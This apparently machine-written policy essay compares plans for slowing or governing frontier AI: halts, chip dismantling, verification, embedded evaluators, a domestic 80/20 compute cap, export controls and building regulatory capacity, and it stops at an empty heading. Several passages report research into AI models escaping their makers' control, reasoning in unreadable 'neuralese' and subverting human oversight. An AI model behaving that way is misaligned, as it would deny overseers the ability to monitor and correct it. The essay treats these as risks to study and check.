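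The AI Futures Project would therefore rather use the years of a deal to get safety research from more capable AIs. According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, the scenario recommends Plan S to readers who think the deal would be stable and that more capable AIs would add more danger than help. It also describes the best form of Plan S as a stop, then several years of planning, then a resumption. Lifland would make the stop last at least three to five years. This version of Plan S is close to Plan A with a longer opening pause, so supporters of the two plans could ask for the same first provisions and put off their disagreement until it was time to resume training.

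### Dismantling chip production

A more drastic proposal would make a halt hard to reverse even if its treaty collapsed. The commenter who told the story of the Indian model suggests that China and America's allies destroy many of their AI chips and the factories that make them. They would also destroy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, destroy the equipment for building those machines, and break up the teams that know how to use them. If the treaty then failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier models again. Scher and colleagues give a similar figure of a decade or more, but they would keep the chips so that people can continue using today's AI.

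Dismantling would need enormous political support at the start and probably less later, whereas an ordinary halt needs support for as long as it lasts. The commenter expects dismantling to do little harm outside the AI industry, which is hard to believe because the same factories and machines also produce processors for phones and laptops. The commenter also argues that Plan A would be costly at first, because investors would doubt that its opening pause would end, and the stock market would crash 30–50% as much as it would under dismantling.

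The AI Futures Project replied that dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but it worries about secret projects. Under Plan A, everyone would have advanced AI, so a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would bring little advantage. In a world without advanced AI, a decade of secret work on algorithms might bring such a project close to superintelligence. The commenter puts the chance that spies would find the project at over 70%, and adds that most of its chips would probably break after about five years. Even if the project succeeded, there would be no robot industry for it to take over. How reassuring this is depends on how much a superintelligence could do without factories, which is disputed.

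### What advocates should ask for

Someone who believes that only a halt is enough still has to decide whether to campaign for one. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, advises against smaller first steps that merely keep the option of a halt open, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. But Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, offer a staged route because governments might accept its early steps now.

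Voters may be readier for a halt than officials are. In a US survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. But support for a ban can shrink when people are offered an alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that, in a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the question included safety standards as another option. Banning local data centres is different from halting AI research, but the drop suggests that a campaign for a halt could lose many supporters to a more moderate campaign.

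*AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that moderation has failed. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required safety protocols and yearly audits for the largest models. AI companies still fought it, and the governor vetoed it. The post concludes that advocates should make a pause a serious public option, even if they later settle for something else. One veto is weak evidence, since a stricter bill might have lost by more. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to pause if everyone else does, can rally only a limited number of people. A blunter demand has not drawn large numbers either. By the forum post's count, only a little over 1,000 people had pledged to join a march on Washington named after Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

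*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, with 2,772 people in total, that tested whether a radical group makes a moderate one look more reasonable. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group that wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to eating animals. The group used either peaceful protest or radical tactics, such as blocking traffic and dousing delivery trucks with blood. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

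Radical tactics by the first group raised average support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25. In the second experiment, on the climate movement, support rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a different scale. Both effects are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. A radical demand had no clear effect on support for the moderates, although it made people identify with them slightly more. It reduced support for the group that made it from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the drop that radical tactics caused.

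A campaign for an AI halt most closely resembles the condition in which the first group had radical demands but peaceful tactics. Support for the moderates in that condition was 5.12, compared with 4.90 when the first group was moderate in both demands and tactics. With roughly 280 people in each condition, chance could easily explain that gap. Simpson and colleagues also note that showing people the two groups in quick succession may favour the moderates. Outside an experiment, opponents can try to associate moderates with the radicals.

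Other studies have looked at tactics. *The Radical Flank* reports two experiments with invented newspaper articles about peaceful, violent and mixed movements. Adding a violent faction raised support for the moderates in the British experiment, which had 485 participants, and lowered support for the radicals in the American one, which had 455. Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* used YouGov surveys of the same people before and after Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week blocking the M25 motorway. Support for more moderate climate groups rose, but there were also signs of polarisation, and other news that week may have affected the results.

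This research gives little reason to think that demanding a halt will make Plan A look moderate or that it will damage Plan A's chances. The penalty for the group making the demand may also be smaller than in the animal rights experiment, since a pause on AI is probably much more popular than an end to eating meat.

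## The case for keeping verification and openness and bargaining over the limits

Even if governments reject both a halt and the full Plan A, some parts of the plan may be worth having alone. In a statement that Mowshowitz reprints, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the plan's authors, describes it as fairly robust to partial or lower-quality implementation, and says that its core of "verification and (very strong) transparency" is enough to accomplish a lot. He also thinks a poorly executed version could develop into a better one. On this view, negotiators should keep inspections and open research, and be flexible about how tightly they limit AI.

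### Why checks might come first

Two governments that already inspect each other's data centres can adopt a limit as soon as they both want one. If they set the limit first, they have to trust each other to comply until inspections begin, and the inspection equipment alone may take years to build. Inspections and published research would also give them better evidence about what to restrict.

Good inspections make stricter limits possible as well. Suppose a government would gain *G* by breaking a limit in secret and lose *L* if inspectors caught it, which happens with probability *p*. Cheating is a bad bet when:

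p × L > (1 − p) × G

If inspectors catch half of all violations, a limit deters cheating only when the loss from being caught is larger than the gain from cheating undetected. If they catch 90%, it deters cheating even when the gain is almost nine times the loss. A strict limit usually makes cheating more tempting, because a secret project gets further ahead when everyone else has stopped advancing. Governments with weak inspections should therefore start with loose limits and tighten them as inspections improve. This reasoning fails if a government expects a secret superintelligence to give it permanent control over its rivals, unless inspectors can catch the project early enough to stop it.

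Verification researchers make a similar case. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that the ability to enforce rules would build confidence that others are complying, which would give countries more reason to cooperate. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, early research and changes in state policy could make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk, but detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons would face severe political obstacles.

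### What the authors would give up

In its reply to the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the AI Futures Project concedes that Plan A "would still work OK" without its ban on advanced open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It concedes the same about the limits on private use. According to the critique, Plan A would let people use AI without the data centre keeping any record on at most 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing power worldwide. It would allow 100 million more with a looser, probabilistic form of privacy and 100 billion with none. At those ceilings, about a millionth of all use would be fully private, so there is plenty of room to raise the cap on fully private use in response to critics who worry about surveillance.

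The reply, written quickly and late at night, claims only that the weaker plan would still beat the alternatives proposed so far. Its concession on open weights is also hard to extend to very capable models, because Plan A says elsewhere that keeping weights secure will probably become necessary once AIs match top human experts. The two positions are consistent only if open models stay below that level.

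Several other provisions look negotiable:

- **The role of other countries.** Astral Codex Ten calls their inclusion a nice gesture that is not strictly necessary, because no third country can do much with AI. Scher and colleagues expect the next competitor to catch up within a couple of years, so this would hold only for a short deal.
- **How governments settle disputes.** The AI Futures Project debated how much structure to propose, chose very little, and says it would accept a better design.
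- **What the limit applies to.** The AI Futures Project suggests a version that mainly caps compute instead of regulating algorithms. This would be easier to enforce and would leave less of a compute overhang.
- **Full openness.** It also names filtered transparency as a variant that might be much easier to pass while keeping many of the benefits, though it presents this as a question for further research.

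None of these concessions removes the slowdown. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo listed buying time as Plan A's first founding principle and total research transparency as its second. Greenblatt's shorter description of the core leaves the slowdown out. A negotiator who followed Greenblatt's wording could end up with an agreement that lets inspectors monitor the AI race but doesn't slow it.

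### A first deal without limits

Nick Marsh would accept a first deal that doesn't require the United States or China to stop training any AI models. Each country would tell the other about its progress in AI and let the other verify its large data centres. Marsh wants the US government to begin planning such a deal soon, because verification gets harder as China builds its own chip supply chain and the world's stock of chips grows.

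The deal requires nothing of AI users and does not slow any company down. Its main drawback is the loss of secrecy. Each government would admit a rival's inspectors and receive in return only information and a better chance of a later agreement. The leading country would probably learn less than it revealed. A government might also discover that its rival was closer than it had thought, and speed up in response.

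Inspectors could limit these problems by starting with facts that reveal little sensitive information. The UN (2025) lists several properties of AI development that inspectors could verify now or soon, including how much compute a developer has, where it is, and how much of it goes to training. Counting chips, for example, reveals far less than reading the code that runs on them.

Marsh expects two suspicions to threaten any deal: that the other side has hidden chips, and that it is using declared chips for forbidden training. He proposes a chip registry to address the first and a retrofit that limits chips to inference to address the second. The US government could start work on both without China's agreement.

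### Building the registry

At its simplest, the registry is a database of the location and owner of each AI chip above a certain performance. Marsh thinks American intelligence agencies could find a high proportion of the world's compute without foreign help. Within the United States, officials could probably use Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from companies. They could later compare their records with a Chinese registry.

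New chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay would limit how far away it could be. If a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the signal was sent, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. This method requires no visit to the chip and may reveal only its general location. But the chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists protection against tampering by states among the unsolved problems, along with owners' privacy, the variety of chip designs, and the time needed to produce the hardware at scale.

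The domestic part of the registry is therefore close to ready, but a version that both Beijing and Washington would trust is not. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute unilaterally. It also wants the government to coordinate building one fully verifiable data centre, where engineers could test the whole system.

### Fitting the retrofit

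Marsh wants the retrofit because AI companies will be very powerful by the time a deal is possible, and they would lobby hard against any plan that unplugged their chips. He wants the government to pay engineers to develop it and test it on small data centres. New data centres would then have to allow quick conversion. A few thousand vetted installers and auditors would do the retrofitting if a deal were reached.

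In a data centre, chips sit in cabinets called racks, which are connected by two networks. The back-end network carries the updates that racks exchange during training. The front-end network mostly carries users' questions and the model's answers. Plan A would remove the back-end network, but this would do little by itself because the front end can carry perhaps a quarter as much data as the back end. Installers would also have to cap the front end's speed.

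A cap of 10 megabytes per second for each rack would probably be enough for text, though it could hamper services that generate video. At that speed, a rack would need more than a day to send one full update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight. But developers can compress the updates and send them less often. The team that trained Covenant-72B, a much smaller model, made its updates 146 times smaller and sent them every 30 steps. If the same method worked for a model with a trillion weights and each step took 10 seconds, a rack would spend about 46 minutes sending data for every 5 minutes of computing, so training would run only about ten times slower.

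The retrofit probably does not slow training enough. If 1.5% of the world's chips are hidden, declared sites remain the better place to cheat until the retrofit slows training there by a factor of roughly 65. On the other hand, the Covenant-72B project linked only 20 copies of its model, while a frontier project would need thousands, and nobody knows how well the method works at that scale.

Another possible check is to wipe each rack's memory regularly, so that the rack loses any new data before it can send much of it out. In an early test by Amodo Design, a wipe that inspectors could confirm took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Keeping storage drives outside the racks might cut the time to under an hour.

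Inspectors could also rerun tasks from the random samples of traffic that network taps provide. If they could rerun one task in a thousand, a cheat who ran 1,000 forbidden tasks would have a 63% chance of getting caught, and one who ran 5,000 would have a 99% chance. A large training run would need far more tasks than that, so inspectors would very likely catch it unless the cheat could disguise training as ordinary use. Telling the two apart automatically is still an open problem.

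Inspectors would want to supply the computer used for the reruns so that the host could not rig it, but that computer might leak the host's secrets. Cankaya estimates that physical isolation could limit the leak to a few kilobits per second for less than 1% of a data centre's cost. At one kilobit per second, leaking a model with a trillion weights would take about 250 years, but a new training method might fit on a few pages and could leak within minutes. This matters less under Plan A, because companies would have published the method anyway. A reduced version that kept inspections but dropped openness would need much better protection for secrets, so the two parts of Greenblatt's core are harder to separate than they look.

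Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The registry and retrofit together would probably cost single-digit billions of dollars at first, and then roughly 0.1 to 1% of the price of each new data centre, or $50 million to $500 million for a $50 billion site. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* guesses that Plan A's rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. It also notes that the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year, so a 3% rise would cancel about one month of progress.

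### Filtered transparency in practice

In Plan A's version of filtered transparency, AI researchers would work inside a secure site with American and Chinese auditors. Anything could enter the site, but only three things could leave: reports that both governments had approved and perhaps redacted, model weights going to the data centres that serve customers, and the researchers.

Nobody has built such a site, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has tried the reporting part. Its Frontier Risk Report examined the danger that AIs inside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta might escape their makers' control. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the project, has described how it worked.

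METR had to decide what argument about risk it wanted to make before it could write questions to fill in the parts. Each question needed an obvious link to misalignment. For instance, METR could ask whether a company's models reasoned in "neuralese", internal numbers that people cannot read, instead of in English. All four companies said no. METR could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, though an answer might have pointed to dangers that nobody at METR had thought of. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors.

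Staff at each company passed the answers up to lawyers and communications teams, who sent back an official response. The companies could redact whatever they had shared. Until they finished, which took months, only a small group inside METR could see the full material or discuss it. In a related exercise, only one employee could, and he spent three weeks hiding how the work was going from his own manager. Once METR could talk to more people, those people quickly raised considerations the small group had missed.

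The last detail is good evidence for full openness, because it shows the harm that secrecy did in one real case. Cotra still expects that governments will have to settle for third-party auditing, and thinks it could achieve a lot.

### Assessors inside the companies

In June 2026, companies still tightly controlled what outsiders published. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the model, its unedited reasoning and some written answers, but OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the report. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise.

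Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work on these terms. Anthropic says it cannot simply publish its evidence, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that the company cannot veto their reports.

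OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and listed four groups, each with an agreed scope: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control over themselves or their successors.

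| Arrangement | What assessors can see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Written answers to agreed questions | Can redact what it shared |
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model, its reasoning, some written answers | Must approve the report, in effect a veto |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Internal tools, with access like an employee's | Can require redactions, cannot veto |
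| Four groups at OpenAI, November 2026 | Material within each group's agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

The first major result came in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR saw the private version of the Risk Report and a lot of other unpublished data. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

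*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Outsiders thus learned something important that they would otherwise have missed, though they still could not check most of the evidence.

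The OpenAI arrangement looks weaker. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the voluntary pilots but says they do not meet Altman's pledge. Many safety researchers told NPR much the same in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By early December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's work, perhaps too much for it to reach a firm conclusion. The public knows about the problem because Apollo had negotiated the right to explain publicly what limited its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". A government that accepts filtered transparency should insist on this right, because it makes excessive redaction visible.

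The assessors also depend on the companies they assess. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. A law could fix the last problem by requiring access, as laws already require some disclosures. A deal with China would also have to give Chinese auditors their own access, because Beijing has little reason to trust an American nonprofit whose reports an American company can redact.

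### What openness cannot stop

METR could report that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold, but it could not make the company act on it. Two governments that could see each other's research but had not agreed on any limits would be in the same position.

Plan A's scenario shows how bargaining over the limits might go when a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators see no need for one, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until China agrees. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that international agreements are supposed to replace this kind of contest with procedures, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system does for trade. According to the critique, neither country is likely to make its economy vulnerable to the other without knowing how they would settle disagreements.

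The AI Futures Project answers that even with little structure, openness backed by the threat to destroy each other's chips would be a significant improvement on the present. That seems right, since governments would argue earlier and with better information. But a reduced version that postpones the limits relies more on such loosely structured bargaining. A sensible compromise might be to leave the limits undecided but agree on who can propose one, which evidence counts, and what happens to the disputed research in the meantime.

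Openness also helps only if someone acts on what it reveals. In some of the failure scenarios that Plan A describes, the monitoring works, but regulators still defer too much to the companies. Publishing the evidence would let academics, courts and rival companies challenge them, whereas filtered transparency would leave that to a small group of auditors.

### What openness gives to rivals

Total research transparency would wipe out some of the world's most valuable trade secrets and a large part of the United States' lead over China. Plan A predicts that the leading companies and much of the US executive branch will oppose such transparency. It also warns that companies might avoid research that could embarrass them, such as tests for misbehaviour, if they had to publish the results.

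Secret projects would benefit too, which is a real drawback but a much smaller one than it sounds. The paper's very rough guess is that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to them under total transparency and 47% under filtered transparency. The difference is small because researchers who go home at night take ideas with them. Only a site that nobody could leave would reduce the leakage much further, to about 14%. If these shares stayed constant, five years of total transparency would give a secret project the equivalent of one more year of the world's algorithmic progress than five years of filtered transparency.

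A less obvious drawback of filtered transparency is that it restores companies' incentive to race for better algorithms. If only auditors see the research, a company can profit from a dangerous method such as neuralese, so it has a reason to persuade the government that the method is safe. A plan that switches to filtered transparency therefore has to rely more on the limits, which leaves less room to give them up in negotiations.

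The hardest problem for Greenblatt's view is that openness and foreign inspections may be the least popular parts of the plan. Giving up limits to preserve openness and inspections could save companies a lot of money without making the agreement much easier to sign. A government with little political support can still build the registry and test the retrofit at home, because neither requires it to reveal anything to a rival.

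## The case for regulating one country first

Besides counting chips and testing the retrofit at home, the US government could limit its own AI companies without waiting for China. The AI Futures Project calls this "Domestic-first Plan A". The United States would regulate AI strictly enough to reduce the risk of takeover to an acceptable level, which would require a long slowdown. Other countries might then pass similar rules, and a treaty would be unnecessary. If they didn't, the United States would move on to Plan A.

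### Why Kokotajlo now prefers this order

In *AI 2040*, Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, and little else important happens until the deal with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, in August 2026 that he may regret this. He sympathizes with a criticism from Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher. As Kokotajlo describes it, Ngo thinks the scenario reinforces a harmful story about a race with China. A country that loses control of its AIs has not won anything, so it may be better to deny that there is a race to win.

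Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the scenario was "too DC-brained". It assumed that the United States would not regulate AI unless China did too, so a huge deal with inspections had to come first. But many Americans already want heavy regulation, whatever other countries do. Kokotajlo thinks domestic rules might be easier to pass than a deal, and that China is more likely to accept a deal if the United States already follows a good version of it.

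Domestic rules would also give regulators practice. Kokotajlo thinks Plan A is most likely to fail because regulators approve a dangerous AI by mistake, probably early in the deal, when they have the least experience. A country that started regulating two years before the deal could make some of its mistakes while AIs were weaker.

Lifland's estimates give some support to this order. Hamamoto reports that he puts the risk of takeover at 55% under Plan C+, which has domestic regulation but no deal, against 75% in an open race, 60% under Plan C and 28% under Plan A. Most of the benefit would therefore still come from the deal, but waiting for one is a poor bet. Suppose the United States does nothing at home while it holds out for Plan A, succeeds with probability *q*, and otherwise ends up in an open race. Then:

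risk of takeover = 28% × q + 75% × (1 − q)

This is lower than 55% only if *q* is above 43%. If the United States would fall back on Plan C instead of an open race, *q* still has to be above 16%. The paper puts the chance of Plan A at 3 to 15%. By these rough numbers, regulating at home is the better choice even if China never responds.

C+ is a weak version of the idea, though. Lifland expects it to leave about a year and a half between AIs that automate coding and AIs that could take over, compared with one year in an open race and six years under Plan A. Domestic rules would have to be much stricter to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

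### The smaller policies

The 2027 chapter of *AI 2040* includes an "incremental AI policy wishlist" of measures that the United States could adopt without a deal. Most of them keep part of Plan A.

| Measure | What it preserves from Plan A | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the share of compute used for research | Some of the slowdown | A ceiling on capabilities |
| Limit on the gap between internal and public models | Wide access to AI, and public knowledge of what it can do | Published training methods |
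| Chip tracking | The registry | Checks on what the chips do |
| Whistleblower protection | Some of the openness | Regular access for outsiders |
| Government expertise | Regulators able to judge whether a model is safe | The legal power to stop it |

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* rejects most of Plan A but supports the limit on the gap, because it would help the public understand AI and share in its benefits. The limit could also slow development, because a company that thought its newest model was too dangerous to release would have to stop improving it. But a company in a hurry might release the model anyway, so the limit needs a safety test alongside it.

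Whistleblowers can report only what they happen to see. Kokotajlo would also require companies to publish the documents that set out how their models should behave, and to give government auditors more detail about training so they could look for hidden biases or secret agendas.

To build expertise, Marsh suggests a joint committee of Congress that would spend two years investigating the possibility of an intelligence explosion. It would have specialist staff and could subpoena the heads of AI companies. Because federal pay is too low to compete with the industry, government agencies could borrow experts from nonprofits and universities, which could keep paying most of their salaries. Marsh concedes that more capable officials might pass bad rules or help a president take control of the AI industry, but considers this a minor drawback. Kokotajlo would address this drawback by having a congressional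 committee or the Supreme Court oversee the president's decisions about AI.

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) make 23 recommendations of their own in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, published by IFP. These include transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated research, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The overlap suggests that these measures need the least political will. But IFP wants to avoid policies that systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries, and a US-only cap on research might do that.

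### What an 80/20 rule would do

Kokotajlo calls the cap on research compute somewhat ambitious, but more feasible than people in Washington would expect. Frontier companies could use only 20% of their compute for research and training, and would have to use the other 80% to serve customers. He guesses that they now use "maybe half" for research and training, and that the cap would slow progress by 25 to 50%.

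A drop from 50% to 20% is a 2.5-fold cut. If a tenfold cut makes progress six times slower, the power law used earlier for secret projects gives:

slowdown = 2.5^0.78 ≈ 2

Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a milder estimate, in which a tenfold cut makes progress only about three times slower. In that case the rule would slow progress by a factor of 1.5, or about 35%. The table shows that the slowdown depends heavily on the current share, and Kokotajlo's figure for that share is only an offhand guess.

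| Share now used for research | Cut in research compute | Slowdown (from the 80% interval) | Slowdown on the milder estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 times | 1.7 times (1.5–1.9) | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 2.5 times | 2 times (1.6–2.3) | 1.5 times |
| 60% | 3 times | 2.4 times (1.8–2.7) | 1.7 times |
| 70% | 3.5 times | 2.7 times (2.0–3.1) | 1.8 times |

The sixfold figure applies to an intelligence explosion, in which AIs do the research. The effect of a cut may be smaller while progress still depends heavily on human researchers.

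A twofold slowdown would stretch Lifland's one-year takeoff to two years. To reach the six years he expects under Plan A, a company that now uses half its compute for research would have to cut that to 5%. The rule also lets research compute grow with the company's total compute. If a company doubled its total every year, its research compute would return to its old level in about 16 months. The company would still progress more slowly than without the rule, but the rule wouldn't stop it from reaching superintelligence.

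Customers would get 60% more compute if their share rose from 50% to 80%, and Kokotajlo expects prices to fall a little. This makes the rule easier to defend to voters than a halt. But the rule would also create a compute overhang, because companies could move the same chips back to research if a later government repealed it. A company that raised its research share from 20% to 100% would have five times as much compute for research and could progress about three and a half times faster.

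Companies might also relabel research as work for customers. Kokotajlo thinks the rule would be fairly easy to enforce, because inspectors would need only a rough idea of what each data centre was doing. That may be enough to spot a large training run, but it may not reveal research done by AIs, because these are finished models running much as they would for a paying customer. A company could also sell cheap access to a friendly firm that did research on its behalf. The rule would have to count work for affiliates and contractors as research, and auditors would need to see customer records as well as network traffic. If safety research counts towards the 20%, companies may cut it first, but if it is exempt, they have a reason to describe other research as safety work.

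Moving research abroad looks easier to prevent. Congress could apply the rule to all the compute an American company uses, wherever it is. A company that moved its headquarters would still need advanced chips, and the US government could block their export to data centres that broke the rule. In 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to stop the deployment of a Claude model, which Kokotajlo sees as evidence that the government can change course quickly. Small companies need different treatment, because a start-up with no customers could do almost no research under a strict 80/20 split.

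### Whether slowing the United States slows China

The strongest political objection is that China would catch up. Kokotajlo replies that China might gain a little, but much of its progress comes from the United States. Chinese companies can see which products succeed, as when Anthropic invested heavily in coding agents and others followed. Secret methods leak, and he assumes that Chinese spies have deeply penetrated all American AI companies. Chinese developers can also distill American models. He concludes that slowing American progress may be the most effective way to slow Chinese progress.

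Anthropic supports part of this account. It reports that Chinese companies have world-class talent but too little compute, and that they have stayed close through loopholes in American export controls and large-scale distillation. Anthropic wants tighter controls, so it has a reason to stress these causes. Neither source measures how much of Chinese progress depends on copying. A steady gap between the two countries could result from copying or from independent research at about the same pace.

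The American lead over China in AI models is small. Kokotajlo put it at about six months in August 2026, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts it at perhaps eight. Suppose both countries now progress equally fast and a new rule halves the American pace. If a share *f* of Chinese progress comes from copying and slows along with American progress, China's pace falls by *f*/2, and a six-month lead lasts 12 ÷ (1 − *f*) months.

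| Share of Chinese progress that comes from copying | Fall in China's pace | Time until a 6-month lead is gone | Time until an 8-month lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 1 year | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 25% | 2 years | 2.7 years |
| 80% | 40% | 5 years | 6.7 years |
| 90% | 45% | 10 years | 13 years |

If the 80/20 rule stretched a takeoff from one year to two, the United States could stay ahead throughout as long as at least half of Chinese progress came from copying. This is probably too optimistic, because Chinese companies would have less left to copy as they caught up. Kokotajlo's argument therefore works best for a slowdown of a year or two, and it can't support a ten-year slowdown without a deal.

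The smaller policies also affect copying. Limiting the gap between internal and public models would give Chinese developers better models to distil sooner, while better security would reduce copying. If American companies could prevent theft and distillation, slowing those companies would no longer slow China as much, but Chinese companies would already have lost an important source of progress. The United States could then slow down with less risk of losing its lead.

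The critique argues that China is less certain to fall behind, since it leads in electricity, power plants, industrial robots and many other technologies, and that its government may see no need for an invasive deal. Kokotajlo agreed that this would weaken China's reasons to sign, but argued that it would give the United States more reason to want a deal.

This reply matters for the domestic-first plan because American restraint would tend to make China less eager for a deal and the United States more eager. Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, since the country in the lead can more easily convince itself that everything is fine. If he is right, a smaller American lead might make the more reluctant side willing to negotiate. If China is the more reluctant side, the United States will have given away a concession it could have traded. An 80/20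 rule would still leave the United States something to trade, since it could offer a stricter cap if China adopted its own cap and let inspectors verify it.

### Export controls as leverage

Export controls on chips limit how far China can catch up while American companies slow down. In his testimony to a Senate committee, *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) defends them as a way to preserve America's technological, economic and national security advantages. Whether they also make a deal more likely depends on which government is reluctant to make one.

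Marsh explains this by comparing a deal with what each country could expect without one. Suppose a deal is worth 10 points to each country, while racing is worth 7 to the United States and 11 to China. China refuses the deal. If export controls move two points from China to the United States, racing is worth 9 to each, and both prefer the deal. But if racing was already worth 9 to each, the same controls raise its value to 11 for the United States, which then refuses. Marsh is therefore unsure whether the controls help, and opinions within the AI Futures Project vary.

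Kokotajlo thinks the existing controls have probably made cooperation less likely. His main worry is that smuggling could leave the Chinese government unable to say where the country's chips are. In that case, Beijing could not prove that it had no secret project, even if both governments wanted a deal. For a deal, he says, it matters more that China knows where its chips are than that the United States does. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them, though he does not hold this view strongly.

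Enforcing chip export controls seems safer than repealing them for a government that plans to slow its own companies first. If a lack of compute is holding Chinese companies back, repeal would remove that obstacle just as American research slowed. But strict enforcement gives China another reason to build its own chip industry, which would make the controls less useful and leave more chips outside American sales records. Marsh finds controls on chip-making equipment somewhat more promising because they delay that industry, although they may strengthen Chinese equipment makers in the long run.

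He is more enthusiastic about allowing exports of chips that can prove their location or support other checks. Chinese companies would then have a legal alternative to smuggling, and each sale would add a chip to the registry that a later deal would need. China would get more compute in the meantime, so the number of chips the United States sells should depend on how much of its lead it can safely give up.

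## The case for building the power to act now and setting limits later

A rule like the 80/20 split would require Congress to restrict AI companies before most of its members are convinced that restrictions are necessary. Congress could instead spend the next few years preparing to regulate, and decide on limits later. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, make the fullest argument for this approach in *Radical Optionality* (2026). They want governments to avoid heavy rules for now while building up the staff, information and legal authority to regulate quickly if that becomes necessary.

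### What radical optionality asks for

The argument starts from four assumptions:

- AI might bring about a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to govern it.
- A technology with such important military uses will need some government oversight.
- Institutions able to provide that oversight take years to build, so governments cannot wait until the AI exists.

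A preview version by Winter and Bullock included a fifth assumption, that the benefits of such AI will probably outweigh its risks. The argument works better without it, because people who expect AI to do more harm than good can also accept the other four.

Most of the measures would help a government learn about AI. Companies would publish some information about their models and report more sensitive details to a federal agency, and auditors would check both. Employees could report serious dangers without fear of being fired, even if their company had broken no law. Governments would test models, hire many more experts, share information with allies and set voluntary security standards for AI companies. Congress would not override state AI laws until it had decided what federal rules it wanted.

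These measures would place little burden on companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The burden on governments could be much greater. Winter and Bullock think governments should spend an "almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparation, since even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify the expense. But the same reasoning could justify a costly limit on training, so their case for preparing first depends on their claim that preparation hardly slows innovation. Preparation on this scale would also require political capital, which supporters of a reduced plan cannot assume they have.

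### The off switch

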